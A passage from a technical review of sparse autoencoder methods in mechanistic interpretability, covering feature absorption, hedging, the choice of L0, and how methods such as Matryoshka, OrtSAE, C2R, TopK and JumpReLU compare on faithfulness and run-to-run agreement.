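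This version works at every layer and detects partial absorption, but it is less strict. In SAEBench's published settings, any active latent with a positive contribution, however small, counts as absorbing. Ordinary interference between features can therefore raise the score.

Both measures use spelling as their only test. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the SAEBench version to families of concepts, but most published scores still come from first-letter tasks. Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench's reliability left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant to measure overall quality.

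### Scores by method, L0 and width

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, L1 autoencoders for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven methods in 2025. Their main results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, 500 million training tokens and average L0 values from about 20 to 1,000.

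| Comparison | Result for absorption |
|---|---|
| Best method | Matryoshka, especially at an L0 of 40–200 |
| Worst method | ReLU with an L1 penalty |
| P-annealing and Gated | P-annealing consistently better |
| Higher L0 | Less absorption |
| Wider dictionaries | More absorption, though only slightly more for Matryoshka |

Matryoshka's advantage largely disappeared above an L0 of 200. As in the SoftSAE tests, L0 can matter as much as the method, so comparing two methods at different L0 values can be misleading.

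Raising L0 too far makes first-letter latents fire on tokens that don't begin with their letter. Chanin and colleagues found that these latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0.

The ranking of ReLU autoencoders reversed between two versions of the benchmark. In the first release, a post also titled *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that ReLU autoencoders had less absorption. When they retrained the ReLU autoencoders with Anthropic's improved L1 recipe from April 2024, these had the most absorption. They concluded that the earlier low absorption scores probably came from a high share of dead latents.

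This explanation fits the effect of width. A dictionary with many dead latents is effectively narrow, with fewer specific latents such as "short" that could absorb a general direction. A low absorption score can therefore indicate a damaged dictionary, and it is hard to interpret without the share of dead latents and the reconstruction error.

### Matryoshka and OrtSAE

A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several nested dictionaries at once. In Jin and colleagues' version, the smallest contains the first 1/32 of the latents, the next three contain the first 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the largest contains all of them. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the training loss adds up their errors.

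Nesting discourages absorption if the general parent latent is in a smaller dictionary than the specific child latent. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent latent but not the child latent. On an input with both features, the squared error is 1 if the parent latent is faithful, because the child is missing, and 2 if absorption keeps the parent latent from activating. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the average error but reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.029λ. If both latents first appear in the same dictionary, nesting doesn't discourage absorption in this way.

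The tradeoff is somewhat worse reconstruction, because some latents have to work in the small dictionaries as well as the full one. The small dictionaries may also encourage feature hedging, in which a latent mixes correlated features because there are too few latents to represent them separately.

OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a penalty when two decoder directions are too similar. The penalty is zero for the faithful code in the example, where the decoder directions are at right angles. It is high for the fully absorbed code, where their cosine is 0.71, and highest for a pure split, where their cosine is 1. Comparing every pair of latents would be slow, so the method compares them only within random groups and on some training steps, which keeps the extra training time below 10%.

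The penalty's weakness is that a model's features may not be at right angles to each other. If "dog" and "golden retriever" have similar directions in the model, the penalty pushes their latents away from those directions.

### Penalising inconsistent use across inputs

Jin and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption both occur because standard sparsity rules apply to each input separately. Nothing requires the same latent to represent a concept across different inputs. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularization (C2R), adds a penalty on column norms to an ordinary autoencoder.

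They begin with a lemma that L1 and TopK strictly favour splitting and absorption over the faithful code. For a parent of strength a and a child of strength b, the L1 penalty on an input with both is

> (1 − α)a + √(α²a² + b²)

This is less than a + b whenever α, a and b are all above zero, because the longest side of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. (The paper's formula for the child latent's direction has α and 1 − α the wrong way round, but its activations match the ones used here.)

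The lemma is sound for absorption under L1, but weaker in two other cases. For TopK, the proof compares only α = 0 with α = 1. Partial absorption saves no active latents, so the count alone doesn't move training gradually towards the absorbed code. If b is zero, as in pure splitting, the formula gives exactly a for every α, so per-input rules neither favour nor penalise the split.

Jin and colleagues next ask when a penalty on column norms pushes absorption down. Let A be the parent's total squared strength on inputs without the child, and let B be the child's total squared strength. The sum of the two norms increases with α when

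> α ≥ 1 / (1 + √(A/B))

In the example, A/B = 0.20/0.05 = 4, so the threshold is 1/3. The penalty reduces absorption above this threshold and increases it below, which is why the partly absorbed code had the lowest sum of norms in the table.

On a trained autoencoder with 65,536 latents, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met the condition. Jin and colleagues treat this as a theoretical guarantee for those pairs, but it guarantees only that the penalty pushes toward less absorption, not that it removes absorption completely. The median A/B was about 82, which puts the threshold at about 0.10. For a typical pair, a plain column-norm penalty would therefore stop reducing absorption when about a tenth of the parent's direction was still in the child latent.

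C2R avoids this by multiplying the norms by a measure of similarity. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction and adds

> ρ² × (sum of the two column norms)

where ρ is the cosine between their directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. In the example, the result is 0 for the faithful code, 0.07 for the partly absorbed one and 0.38 for the fully absorbed one. The faithful code is now the cheapest. It is also the cheapest when five children cover all the parent's occurrences.

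Much of C2R's effect therefore comes from the similarity factor, which makes it resemble OrtSAE. Unlike OrtSAE, C2R penalises similar latents more when they are more active, so it interferes less with rare latents that are still developing. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress real features with similar directions, a weakness it shares with OrtSAE.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Jin and colleagues trained all the autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. Matryoshka, OrtSAE and C2R each add to BatchTopK. The table gives results at k = 100. Except for TopK, the first three columns are averages over five random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. The KL score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions (1 is perfect).

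| Method | Absorption | Latents for 26 letters | KL score | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.268 | 35 | 0.962 | 0.1% |
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 28.5 | 0.962 | 0.1% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 27.8 | 0.960 | 0.1% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 27.5 | 0.962 | 4.6% |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 27 | 0.963 | 0.9% |

C2R cut absorption to about a third of BatchTopK's level without harming reconstruction. Increasing the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 lowered absorption at every step, from 0.193 to 0.043, though the highest weight also worsened reconstruction. Adding C2R to TopK lowered absorption from 0.268 to 0.075. These results are good evidence that the penalty itself causes the reduction.

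Matryoshka had lower absorption scores than C2R in five of six comparisons, so these results don't show that C2R is the best method for reducing absorption. The comparisons covered two layers of Gemma, other training data and two larger models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where every method's absorption score was below 0.01. Jin and colleagues treat Matryoshka separately because it reconstructs less well, but the difference is small. On layer 12 its KL score was 0.960, compared with 0.962 for BatchTopK, and on layer 20 it tied with C2R for the best score.

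C2R's advantage over OrtSAE is also uncertain. C2R had less absorption in all six comparisons, but only one comparison used repeated runs, and its confidence intervals overlap. Adding C2R to OrtSAE lowered absorption only from 0.061 to 0.052.

Apart from TopK, the methods have nearly the same splitting scores, ranging from 27 to 28.5 latents for 26 letters, and the confidence intervals overlap. First letters may be a poor test of splitting at this level of sparsity.

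As with the dead latents in SAEBench, removing the similarity factor from C2R made the dictionary worse even though it reduced absorption. Absorption fell slightly further, to 0.052, but the KL score dropped to 0.844 and the decoder directions overlapped much more.

### Testing the second prediction

The second prediction was that row rules neither favor nor penalize pure splitting, while a frequency ceiling below a feature's true rate forces the feature to split. The claim about row rules is arithmetically correct, but most of the splitting that researchers observe probably isn't pure, so the claim has little bearing on it. Leask and colleagues found that swapping in the narrower latents lowered L0, and Chanin and colleagues found more splitting at low L0, neither of which would happen if row rules were neutral toward the splitting.

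Pure splitting may also be hard for an autoencoder to learn. Two latents with the same encoder pattern and offset fire on the same inputs. To divide those inputs between them, the encoder has to use some other difference between the inputs, such as the breed of dog or the neighbouring words. The narrower latents can then reconstruct those differences too. The prediction should therefore be that row rules often favour splitting, and are neutral only if the narrower latents have nothing extra to represent.

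The second half follows from counting if the autoencoder still represents the feature on all its inputs. No published experiment seems to measure it. One could test it directly by planting a common feature in synthetic data, lowering the ceiling in steps, and counting the latents aligned with that feature.

### Testing the third prediction

The third prediction was that row rules reward absorption, and that a frequency target resists it only if the target is near the feature's true rate. The first half has strong support from a proof for L1, a toy experiment in which adding a hierarchy was enough to cause absorption, and the presence of absorption in every real autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested. The effect of L0 also fits, since a tighter limit makes each saved latent more valuable.

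But SAEs with a row rule can avoid high absorption. Matryoshka, OrtSAE and C2R all kept BatchTopK's limit on activity and had less than half its absorption. They reduce absorption by adding a penalty for absorbed codes, without setting a firing frequency for any latent.

No method with frequency targets, including Feature Choice and Group Bias Adaptation, appears to have a published absorption score. None of the seven methods in SAEBench sets such a target. Karvonen and colleagues cite Feature Choice in the SAEBench paper but didn't test it. The second half of the prediction is therefore untested.

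In the parent and child example, suppose training uses an L1 penalty and also applies the KL penalty from older sparse autoencoders to the parent latent's firing frequency. With a target of 25%, the KL penalty is zero for the faithful code and 0.0074 for the fully absorbed one. It would need about four times the weight of the L1 penalty to offset the absorbed code's lower L1 penalty. With a target of 20%, the KL penalty is zero for the absorbed code and 0.0070 for the faithful one, so it also favours absorption. A ceiling of 10% would favour absorption too, because absorption brings the parent latent's firing frequency closer to the limit.

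Some indirect evidence suggests that absorption is lower where latents fire more often. A higher L0 raises the mean firing frequency and reduces absorption, while a wider dictionary lowers the mean frequency and increases absorption. Sampled-SAE, which has many dense latents, also had less absorption than BatchTopK. Low ceilings on firing frequency would instead make latents fire less often. But L0 and width also affect absorption directly. L0 changes the benefit of activating one fewer latent, and width changes how many specific latents are available to absorb a general one. Separating these causes would require changing the frequency targets while keeping L0 and width fixed.

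## How many latents should be active

In several of the experiments on absorption, changing L0 made more difference than changing the method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an autoencoder trained far from it learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat any fairly low L0 as valid, and choose between more active latents for better reconstruction and fewer for a simpler description.

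They define the true L0 as the average number of features present on an input. Nobody knows this number for a language model, so their main experiments use synthetic data.

### Two toy models with a known L0

The smaller model had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₀, was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

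Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained at an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the total number of active latents in a batch. They started this autoencoder from the correct dictionary, so a poor starting point couldn't explain any errors. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of f₀, but none of one another's features.

When the correlations with f₀ were negative, the four latents contained a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, they didn't mix. Mixing increased as the correlation got stronger and as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the features. Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

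The larger model had 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature was present on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 was 11. (The frequencies given in the paper add up to only 9.9, so one of the printed numbers is probably slightly off.)

| L0 in training | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed features, especially the latents for common ones |
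| 11 | All the features exactly |
| 18 | Many correct latents, and others that mixed features |

### Feature hedging

This kind of mixing is called feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) first described it in autoencoders with too few latents. In the paper's simplest experiment, one latent had to represent two features, a parent present on 25% of inputs and a child present on a fifth of those. The latent learned mostly the parent's direction, with about a quarter as much of the child's.

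When the parent is present, the average activation is the parent's direction plus 0.2 times the child's. A direction that includes some of the child is therefore closer to these activations on average than the parent's direction alone. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent fired on the same inputs as a pure parent latent would have.

Hedging and absorption have different causes. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in wider dictionaries. Hedging happens when a feature has no latent available and the pressure to reduce reconstruction error forces part of the feature into another latent, so it gets worse in narrower dictionaries.

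A low L0 can cause hedging even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. If an input contains more features than the number of latents allowed to fire, some of those features have no active latent.

*Sparse but Wrong* illustrates the effect with two features of strength 1 and a limit of one active latent. Suppose 40% of inputs contain only f₁, 40% contain both f₁ and f₂, and 20% contain neither. The true dictionary reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses one feature in the second, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent's direction is changed to a mixture of 0.6 f₁ and 0.4 f₂, scaled to length 1, the average falls to 0.15. The error on inputs with only f₁ rises from 0 to 0.31, but the error on inputs with both falls from 1 to 0.08.

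This example fixes the second latent's direction at f₂. If that direction can change too, the error falls to zero, with one latent for f₁ and one for f₁ + f₂. Full absorption also produces the joint direction f₁ + f₂.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of features under a top-k limit. Consider the inputs on which latent i fires and feature j is present, but latent j misses the cut. Let P be the share of such inputs, and let aᵢ and aⱼ be the strengths of the two features. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε changes the average squared error by about

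> −2ε × P × (average of aᵢaⱼ on those inputs)

The tilt increases the error on other inputs only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the overall error. The true dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, which explains why training at 1.8 moved away from it.

The theorem explains only part of the experiment. Both strengths are positive, so the formula favours a positive tilt whether or not the features are correlated. In the experiment, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The paper says the correlation determines the sign, but the formula can't produce a negative one.

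The difference probably comes from the baseline c, which the theorem leaves out. A baseline can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input. Latent i then only has to correct for feature j being more or less common than usual when latent i fires, which depends on the correlation. The one-latent experiments in *Feature Hedging* fit this explanation. When the two features were independent, the latent learned only the first, and the baseline learned the second at a strength of 0.2, its frequency.

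An L0 that is too high causes a different problem. In the fifty-feature model, the true dictionary can still reconstruct every input perfectly at an L0 of 18, but other dictionaries can too, so reconstruction error does not favor the true one. This may be why a high L0 left many latents intact while a low one damaged them all.

### Why better reconstruction can mean worse features

Hedging explains why, in the fifty-feature model at an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a lower error than the true one (2.73 versus 4.88, as reported earlier). At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the true one, although their latents barely resembled the features.

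This undermines the usual way of comparing methods, which is to plot reconstruction against L0 and prefer the method with the higher curve. Below the true L0, such a plot would rank a perfect dictionary lower than one that mixes features, so it could lead researchers to discard a method that always found the true features.

The problem affects only the part of the plot below the true L0, but many published comparisons may fall there. For example, Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU at values of k from 16 to 64. A method could reconstruct better at those values for a good reason, such as less shrinkage, or because it hedges more, and we can't tell which from reconstruction scores alone.

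### Measuring the similarity of decoder directions

If many latents pick up the same frequent feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions:

> c_dec = (2 / (m(m − 1))) × Σ |cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

Suppose latents i and j contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of a shared feature and are otherwise at right angles. Their cosine is γᵢγⱼ, so two latents that each contain 0.3 of the shared feature have a cosine of 0.09.

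In the fifty-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the features had to overlap because they shared only 40 dimensions. With only 25 latents, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. The right L0 therefore depends on the dictionary's width as well as on the model. Even at 7.6, the latents mixed in some of the features that had no latent of their own.

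The measure has several limits:

- Finding the minimum requires training autoencoders at many values of L0.
- The curve is nearly flat just above the true L0, so the measure is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is slightly too high.
- Random directions also overlap. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, their average absolute cosine is about 0.0166. If every latent contained 0.1 of the same feature, this would rise only to about 0.0185.
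- The measure favours right angles even if the model's features don't have them. A dictionary of neuron axes would score a perfect zero. OrtSAE penalises similar directions during training, so its dictionaries could score well whether or not they were faithful.

The measure is therefore more useful for comparing different L0 values within one method than for comparing methods.

An earlier version of the paper used a related measure. It projects each activation onto every decoder direction, pools the projections over a batch of b inputs, sorts them from largest to smallest, and takes the value at position n × b. Most features are absent from any given input, so most projections should be close to zero. Latents that mix features have larger projections on more inputs, which raises this value. On language models, the measure worked best when n was about half the number of latents.

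### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, over a range of L0 values. They calculated the projection measure for each autoencoder. They also trained probes on more than 100 labelled tasks, limiting each probe to a few latents.

On Llama, the projection measure had a clear minimum. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 and had its minimum somewhere in a long, shallow stretch at higher L0. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200, where the probes also did best. On layer 12 of Gemma, the measure for BatchTopK was lowest at an L0 of 200–250.

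These results are good evidence that very low L0 harms the latents, but weaker evidence that 200 is the true L0. On layer 5 of Gemma, the bend matched the peak in probing but the minimum didn't clearly match it, and the choice to use the bend rather than the minimum relied partly on the probing results. A peak in probing also shows only the L0 at which a few latents best predict human labels, and those labels may not correspond to the model's features.

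Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the autoencoders listed on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100. These autoencoders cover different models, layers and widths, so 200 isn't the right standard for all of them. But if a dictionary's true L0 were 200, with one latent per feature, an autoencoder with 50 active latents could detect at most a quarter of the features' occurrences.

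### Too high for some latents and too low for others

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked at the full distribution of projections for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma, with L0s of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000. At 10 and 2,000, the projections were spread widely around zero, as one would expect if latents mixed features. At 200, they were much closer to zero. At 750, most were closer still, but a large separate group had values above 10.

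They suspect that at 750, some latents had become cleaner while others had begun to mix more features. The same L0 would then be too low for some latents and too high for others. The distribution pools all the latents, so it can't confirm this for any particular one.

This can happen because L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, and that sum can be right even when every frequency is wrong. Suppose one feature is present on 20% of inputs and another on 2%, so that together they contribute 0.22 to the true L0. If their latents fire on 16% and 6% of inputs, the latents also contribute 0.22 to the SAE's L0. But the first latent misses at least a fifth of its feature's occurrences, and at least two-thirds of the second latent's firings are false.

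Lifetime sparsity therefore matters even when L0 is right. None of these experiments included a method with frequency targets, so they don't show whether such targets would help.

### One threshold for all latents or one for each

After training, BatchTopK uses a single threshold for all latents, while JumpReLU learns one for each. Suppose feature A has a strength of 10 when present, and interference can raise its latent to as much as 3 when the feature is absent. Feature B has a strength of 2, with interference of up to 1.

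| Threshold | Latent for A | Latent for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 for both | Sometimes fires falsely | Correct |
| 3 for both | Correct | Never fires |
| 3 for A and 1.5 for B | Correct | Correct |

No shared threshold works for both latents. Raising k lowers the threshold, which helps B but harms A.

BatchTopK can partly compensate through the encoder's offsets. Subtracting 1.5 from A's readings would bring the interference down to the shared threshold of 1.5, but would also reduce a true strength of 10 to 8.5 unless the encoder's weights grew to make up for it. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's Gemma autoencoders, the offsets varied much more under BatchTopK than under JumpReLU.

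JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly at low L0, with almost the same F1 scores on the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* at L0 values of 20 and 25. On Gemma, however, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on probing tasks when L0 was high, and its projection measure rose little. JumpReLU's thresholds also became more varied as L0 increased, as one would expect if they were adapting to different latents.

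This fits the idea that separate thresholds help, but the two designs also differ in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU with Anthropic's method, in which the sparsity penalty's gradient updates all the parameters, whereas BatchTopK's threshold receives no gradient. A fairer test would be to train JumpReLU once with separate thresholds and once with a shared one, with everything else the same.

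In the fifty-feature model, JumpReLU also had the advantage that its L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. The rule for a simple count penalty may explain this, since it says a latent should fire when its strength is above √λ. If every real feature has a strength above 2 and all interference is below 0.5, any λ between 0.25 and 4 gives the same firings. In a language model, weak features and interference probably overlap in strength, so this range could be much narrower or disappear.

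Separate thresholds also make L0 less predictable. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU autoencoders trained with a target L0 of 256 and noise added to their readings. At the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203. TopK and BatchTopK kept L0 fixed by design.

### Reasons to doubt a single correct L0

Even the best L0 leaves many errors when the dictionary is too narrow. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the autoencoders had one latent for every four features, raising L0 increased recall but reduced precision. The best F1 score at any L0 was about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974.

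Chanin and colleagues also found that width affected hedging far more than L0 did. They added 64 latents to trained autoencoders, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would produce. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but still present at 65,536. Changing L0 from about 5 to 200 had only a minor effect. But this test mainly detects features that had no latent before the new ones were added. It could miss the mixing in *Sparse but Wrong*, where every feature already had a latent.

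Raising L0 can also make some latents less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that fire on a text still fire on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k. "Rare" latents here are those that fire on 0.5–5% of inputs.

| k | Share of rare latents' firings that survive a paraphrase | Inputs with almost no gap at the cutoff |
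|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The last column counts inputs on which the weakest reading inside the top k was less than 0.01 above the strongest one outside it. On such inputs, a small change in wording can change which latents fire. In the widest autoencoders with k = 128, firings closest to the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Width made little difference. Latents that fired on at least half of all inputs were comparatively stable. Reconstruction improved as k increased, so it did not reveal the problem.

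This supports the idea that one k can suit common latents but not rare ones. It doesn't show that a low k gives more faithful latents, because stability under paraphrase isn't the same as faithfulness. In the narrowest autoencoders, the survival rate for rare latents fell from 80% after 200,000 training tokens to 65% after 10 million, even though the less-trained dictionary is unlikely to be better. Some latents may also fail to survive because they correctly track wording that the paraphrase changed. All the values of k tested were below the 200 or so suggested for Gemma and Llama, although GPT-2 may have a different true L0.

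The best L0 can also depend on what the latents are used for. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses latents to adjust causal estimates for differences between texts. With 128 latents and k from 8 to 64, a smaller k generally reduced the error of the estimates, while a larger k improved coverage, which is how often the confidence interval contains the true effect. Neither score measures whether latents match features, so these results aren't evidence against a true L0, but they do mean that tuning L0 on a practical task won't necessarily find it.

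A true L0 also requires a definite number of features on each input. If a model represents some features very weakly, that number depends on how weak a feature can be before it counts as absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this problem in their toy models because they decide which features are present.

### Setting L0 automatically

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried using c_dec to adjust L0 during training. Their algorithm starts with a high L0, changes it slightly every 100 steps, and uses the effect on c_dec to choose the next change. It starts high because an L0 that is too low, even temporarily, can damage the dictionary permanently. The method worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, where c_dec is noisy, responds slowly and is nearly flat around the correct L0.

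Other methods let the reconstruction task determine how many latents fire. Stępień and colleagues' SoftSAE does this for each input, but the researcher still chooses the average number. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that choice with a function called sparsemax. It subtracts a threshold τ from every reading and sets negative results to zero, choosing τ so that the remaining values add up to 1. Readings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 give τ = 0.4 and activations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so two latents fire.

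If all three readings were ten times as large, only one latent would fire. The number of active latents therefore depends on the scale of the readings, which the autoencoder learns by minimising reconstruction error. Nothing in the method makes that number match the number of features present.

On images processed by CLIP, sparsemax used 24 latents on average. Wang and colleagues retrained TopK and BatchTopK with k = 24 instead of 32 and tested them on a set of food photographs. BatchTopK classified the photographs better than with k = 32 in all five tests, which used different numbers of latents. TopK did better in three and worse in two. This suggests that 24 was better than 32 for BatchTopK on this task, but comparing two values can't show that 24 was the best.

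Another automatic rule, Top-AFA, produced a much higher L0. *ClasSAE* (2026) compared it with other designs that had a target L0 of about 380, while Top-AFA had an L0 of 1,184. Top-AFA explained 99.1% of the variance, compared with 98.6% for JumpReLU, the best of the others. Since Top-AFA used about three times as many active latents, its better reconstruction doesn't show that its L0 was closer to the true one. Testing both sparsemax and Top-AFA on synthetic data with a known L0 would be a more direct check.

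## How the methods compare on tests of faithfulness

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its latents don't match the true features, so comparing methods for faithfulness requires other tests. Training an autoencoder twice and comparing the decoder directions tests indirectly whether they match the true features, without needing a list of those features. Researchers can also use labelled text to check whether latents fire on the right inputs, and edit latents to see how they affect the model's behaviour. Synthetic data allows all of these tests. But few studies run the same test on several sparsity methods, and almost none include a method with frequency targets.

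### Agreement between training runs

An autoencoder's starting weights depend on a random seed. If a model has one set of features and training reliably finds it, runs with different seeds should end with the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan report that only about 30% of latents in that test reappeared in another run, and that L1 autoencoders shared more latents across runs than TopK ones of similar sparsity.

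In a summary of the methods they compared, Chen and colleagues also mark L1 as consistent across runs and TopK as inconsistent. They mark their own method, Group Bias Adaptation, which uses frequency targets, as consistent too, but a yes-or-no mark doesn't show whether it does better or worse than L1.

Delisle and Tan made a wider comparison of five designs on eight language models, with an L0 of roughly 64. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in the other run. They also ranked latents by importance, meaning how much removing the latent from the reconstruction raises the model's loss. The table gives the percentage of live latents that were shared.

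| Method | GPT-2, all latents | GPT-2, top 50 | Gemma-2-2B, all latents | Gemma-2-2B, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 78 | 100 | 71 | 97 |
| Gated | 41 | 11 | 57 | 79 |
| JumpReLU | 43 | 11.5 | 61 | 76 |
| TopK | 47 | 5.5 | 58 | 80.5 |
| BatchTopK | 43 | 17.5 | 60 | 72.5 |

Across the models, L1 autoencoders shared 69–85% of their latents and TopK autoencoders shared 46–66%. The JumpReLU autoencoders here reset their thresholds on a schedule instead of learning them from an L0 penalty, so they may not be representative of JumpReLU autoencoders in general.

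### Why the most important latents disagree

On GPT-2, the latents that matter most to the model are the least repeatable under every method except L1. Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In the middle layers they studied, these values caused one direction (the first principal component) to carry 70–99.9% of the variance.

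A top-k rule allows many codes for a single direction. If the signal along that direction has strength a, one latent pointing the same way can represent it with an activation of a. Two latents tilted 75° away on opposite sides can also represent it, with activations of 1.93a each, because their sideways parts cancel. Both codes reconstruct the signal perfectly and stay within a limit of 64 active latents. The pair could also tilt at another angle or towards another side, so training runs with different seeds learn different latents.

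The tilted latents also look more important than they are. Removing both leaves a squared error of a², the whole signal, but removing only one leaves 3.7a², because nothing cancels the sideways part of the remaining latent. A ranking based on removing one latent at a time therefore puts such latents near the top.

An L1 penalty favours the single latent because the tilted pair has a higher total activation, 3.86a. To test whether this explains the difference between methods, Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activation strengths to TopK on GPT-2. Sharing among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

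The same penalty raised top-50 sharing from 11% to 98% in Gated autoencoders, which already have an L1 penalty on the gates but not on the strengths. With a weaker added penalty, sharing reached 89% when the penalty's gradient acted only on the parameters that set the strengths, and 10% when it acted only through the shared encoder. This is good evidence that penalising strengths makes the top latents agree.

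L1 must also affect repeatability in some way that massive activations don't account for, though. Over the full TopK dictionary, the added penalty raised sharing only from 46% to 57%. In another experiment, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output. In the affected models, top-50 sharing under ordinary TopK rose to between 73% and 99.5%. But over the full dictionary on GPT-2, TopK still shared only 44% of its latents, compared with 82% for L1.

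The penalty also didn't make the latents cleaner. On GPT-2, the number of latents that partly overlapped with the dominant direction (a cosine of roughly 0.1–0.55) rose from 65 to 1,307 out of 3,072. If the model's features don't contain that direction, the runs may be learning the same mixtures of features and the dominant direction.

### How far agreement is evidence of recovery

Disagreement between runs is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. If a model has 16,000 features and the dictionary has 4,000 latents, two runs could find different sets of real features.

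Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that latents are right either. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, but researchers don't generally treat them as the model's features. Absorption and hedging also lower the training loss, so different seeds could easily lead to the same mistakes.

One of Delisle and Tan's experiments shows that latents can be highly repeatable and still describe the model's activations poorly. On Pythia-1.4B, a very heavy penalty on strengths raised sharing over the full dictionary from 62.5% to 92.8%. But it also cut L0 from 64 to about 8, and the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction rose from 23% to 54%.

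### Data with known features

On synthetic data, L1 no longer has the advantage. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best direction match and the best F1 scores. JumpReLU and BatchTopK came next, with similar scores. Plain L1 did poorly on every measure when the data had a deeper feature hierarchy, but it had the best direction match of all the designs when feature strengths varied widely, a result Chanin and Garriga-Alonso couldn't explain.

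Matching Pursuit reconstructed best despite its poor latents. It selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the same features had to share fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its direction match and F1 score fell. Its more flexible encoder seems to have used accidental overlaps between features to reduce the reconstruction error.

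Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking in the experiment where TopK recovered 43% of the features. Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, like BatchTopK and JumpReLU. This could be because SynthSAEBench has hierarchies, which suit Matryoshka's nested dictionaries, whereas Korznikov and colleagues made all features independent.

Their task also has more interference. If k equally strong features with random directions are active in d dimensions, a reading along any one direction picks up noise of about √(k/d) times the strength of a feature. That factor is about 0.45 for their data and 0.21 for SynthSAEBench. A method's rank may depend on how close the task is to impossible.

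The benchmarks also cover different methods. SynthSAEBench doesn't include plain TopK, and Korznikov and colleagues didn't test L1 on their synthetic data. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compares TopK and L1 on a toy model, where TopK does better at an L0 of about 4, but the model has only 22 well-represented features. No independent benchmark includes frequency targets, so the evidence for them comes from Chen and colleagues' own simulations.

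### Labelled concepts

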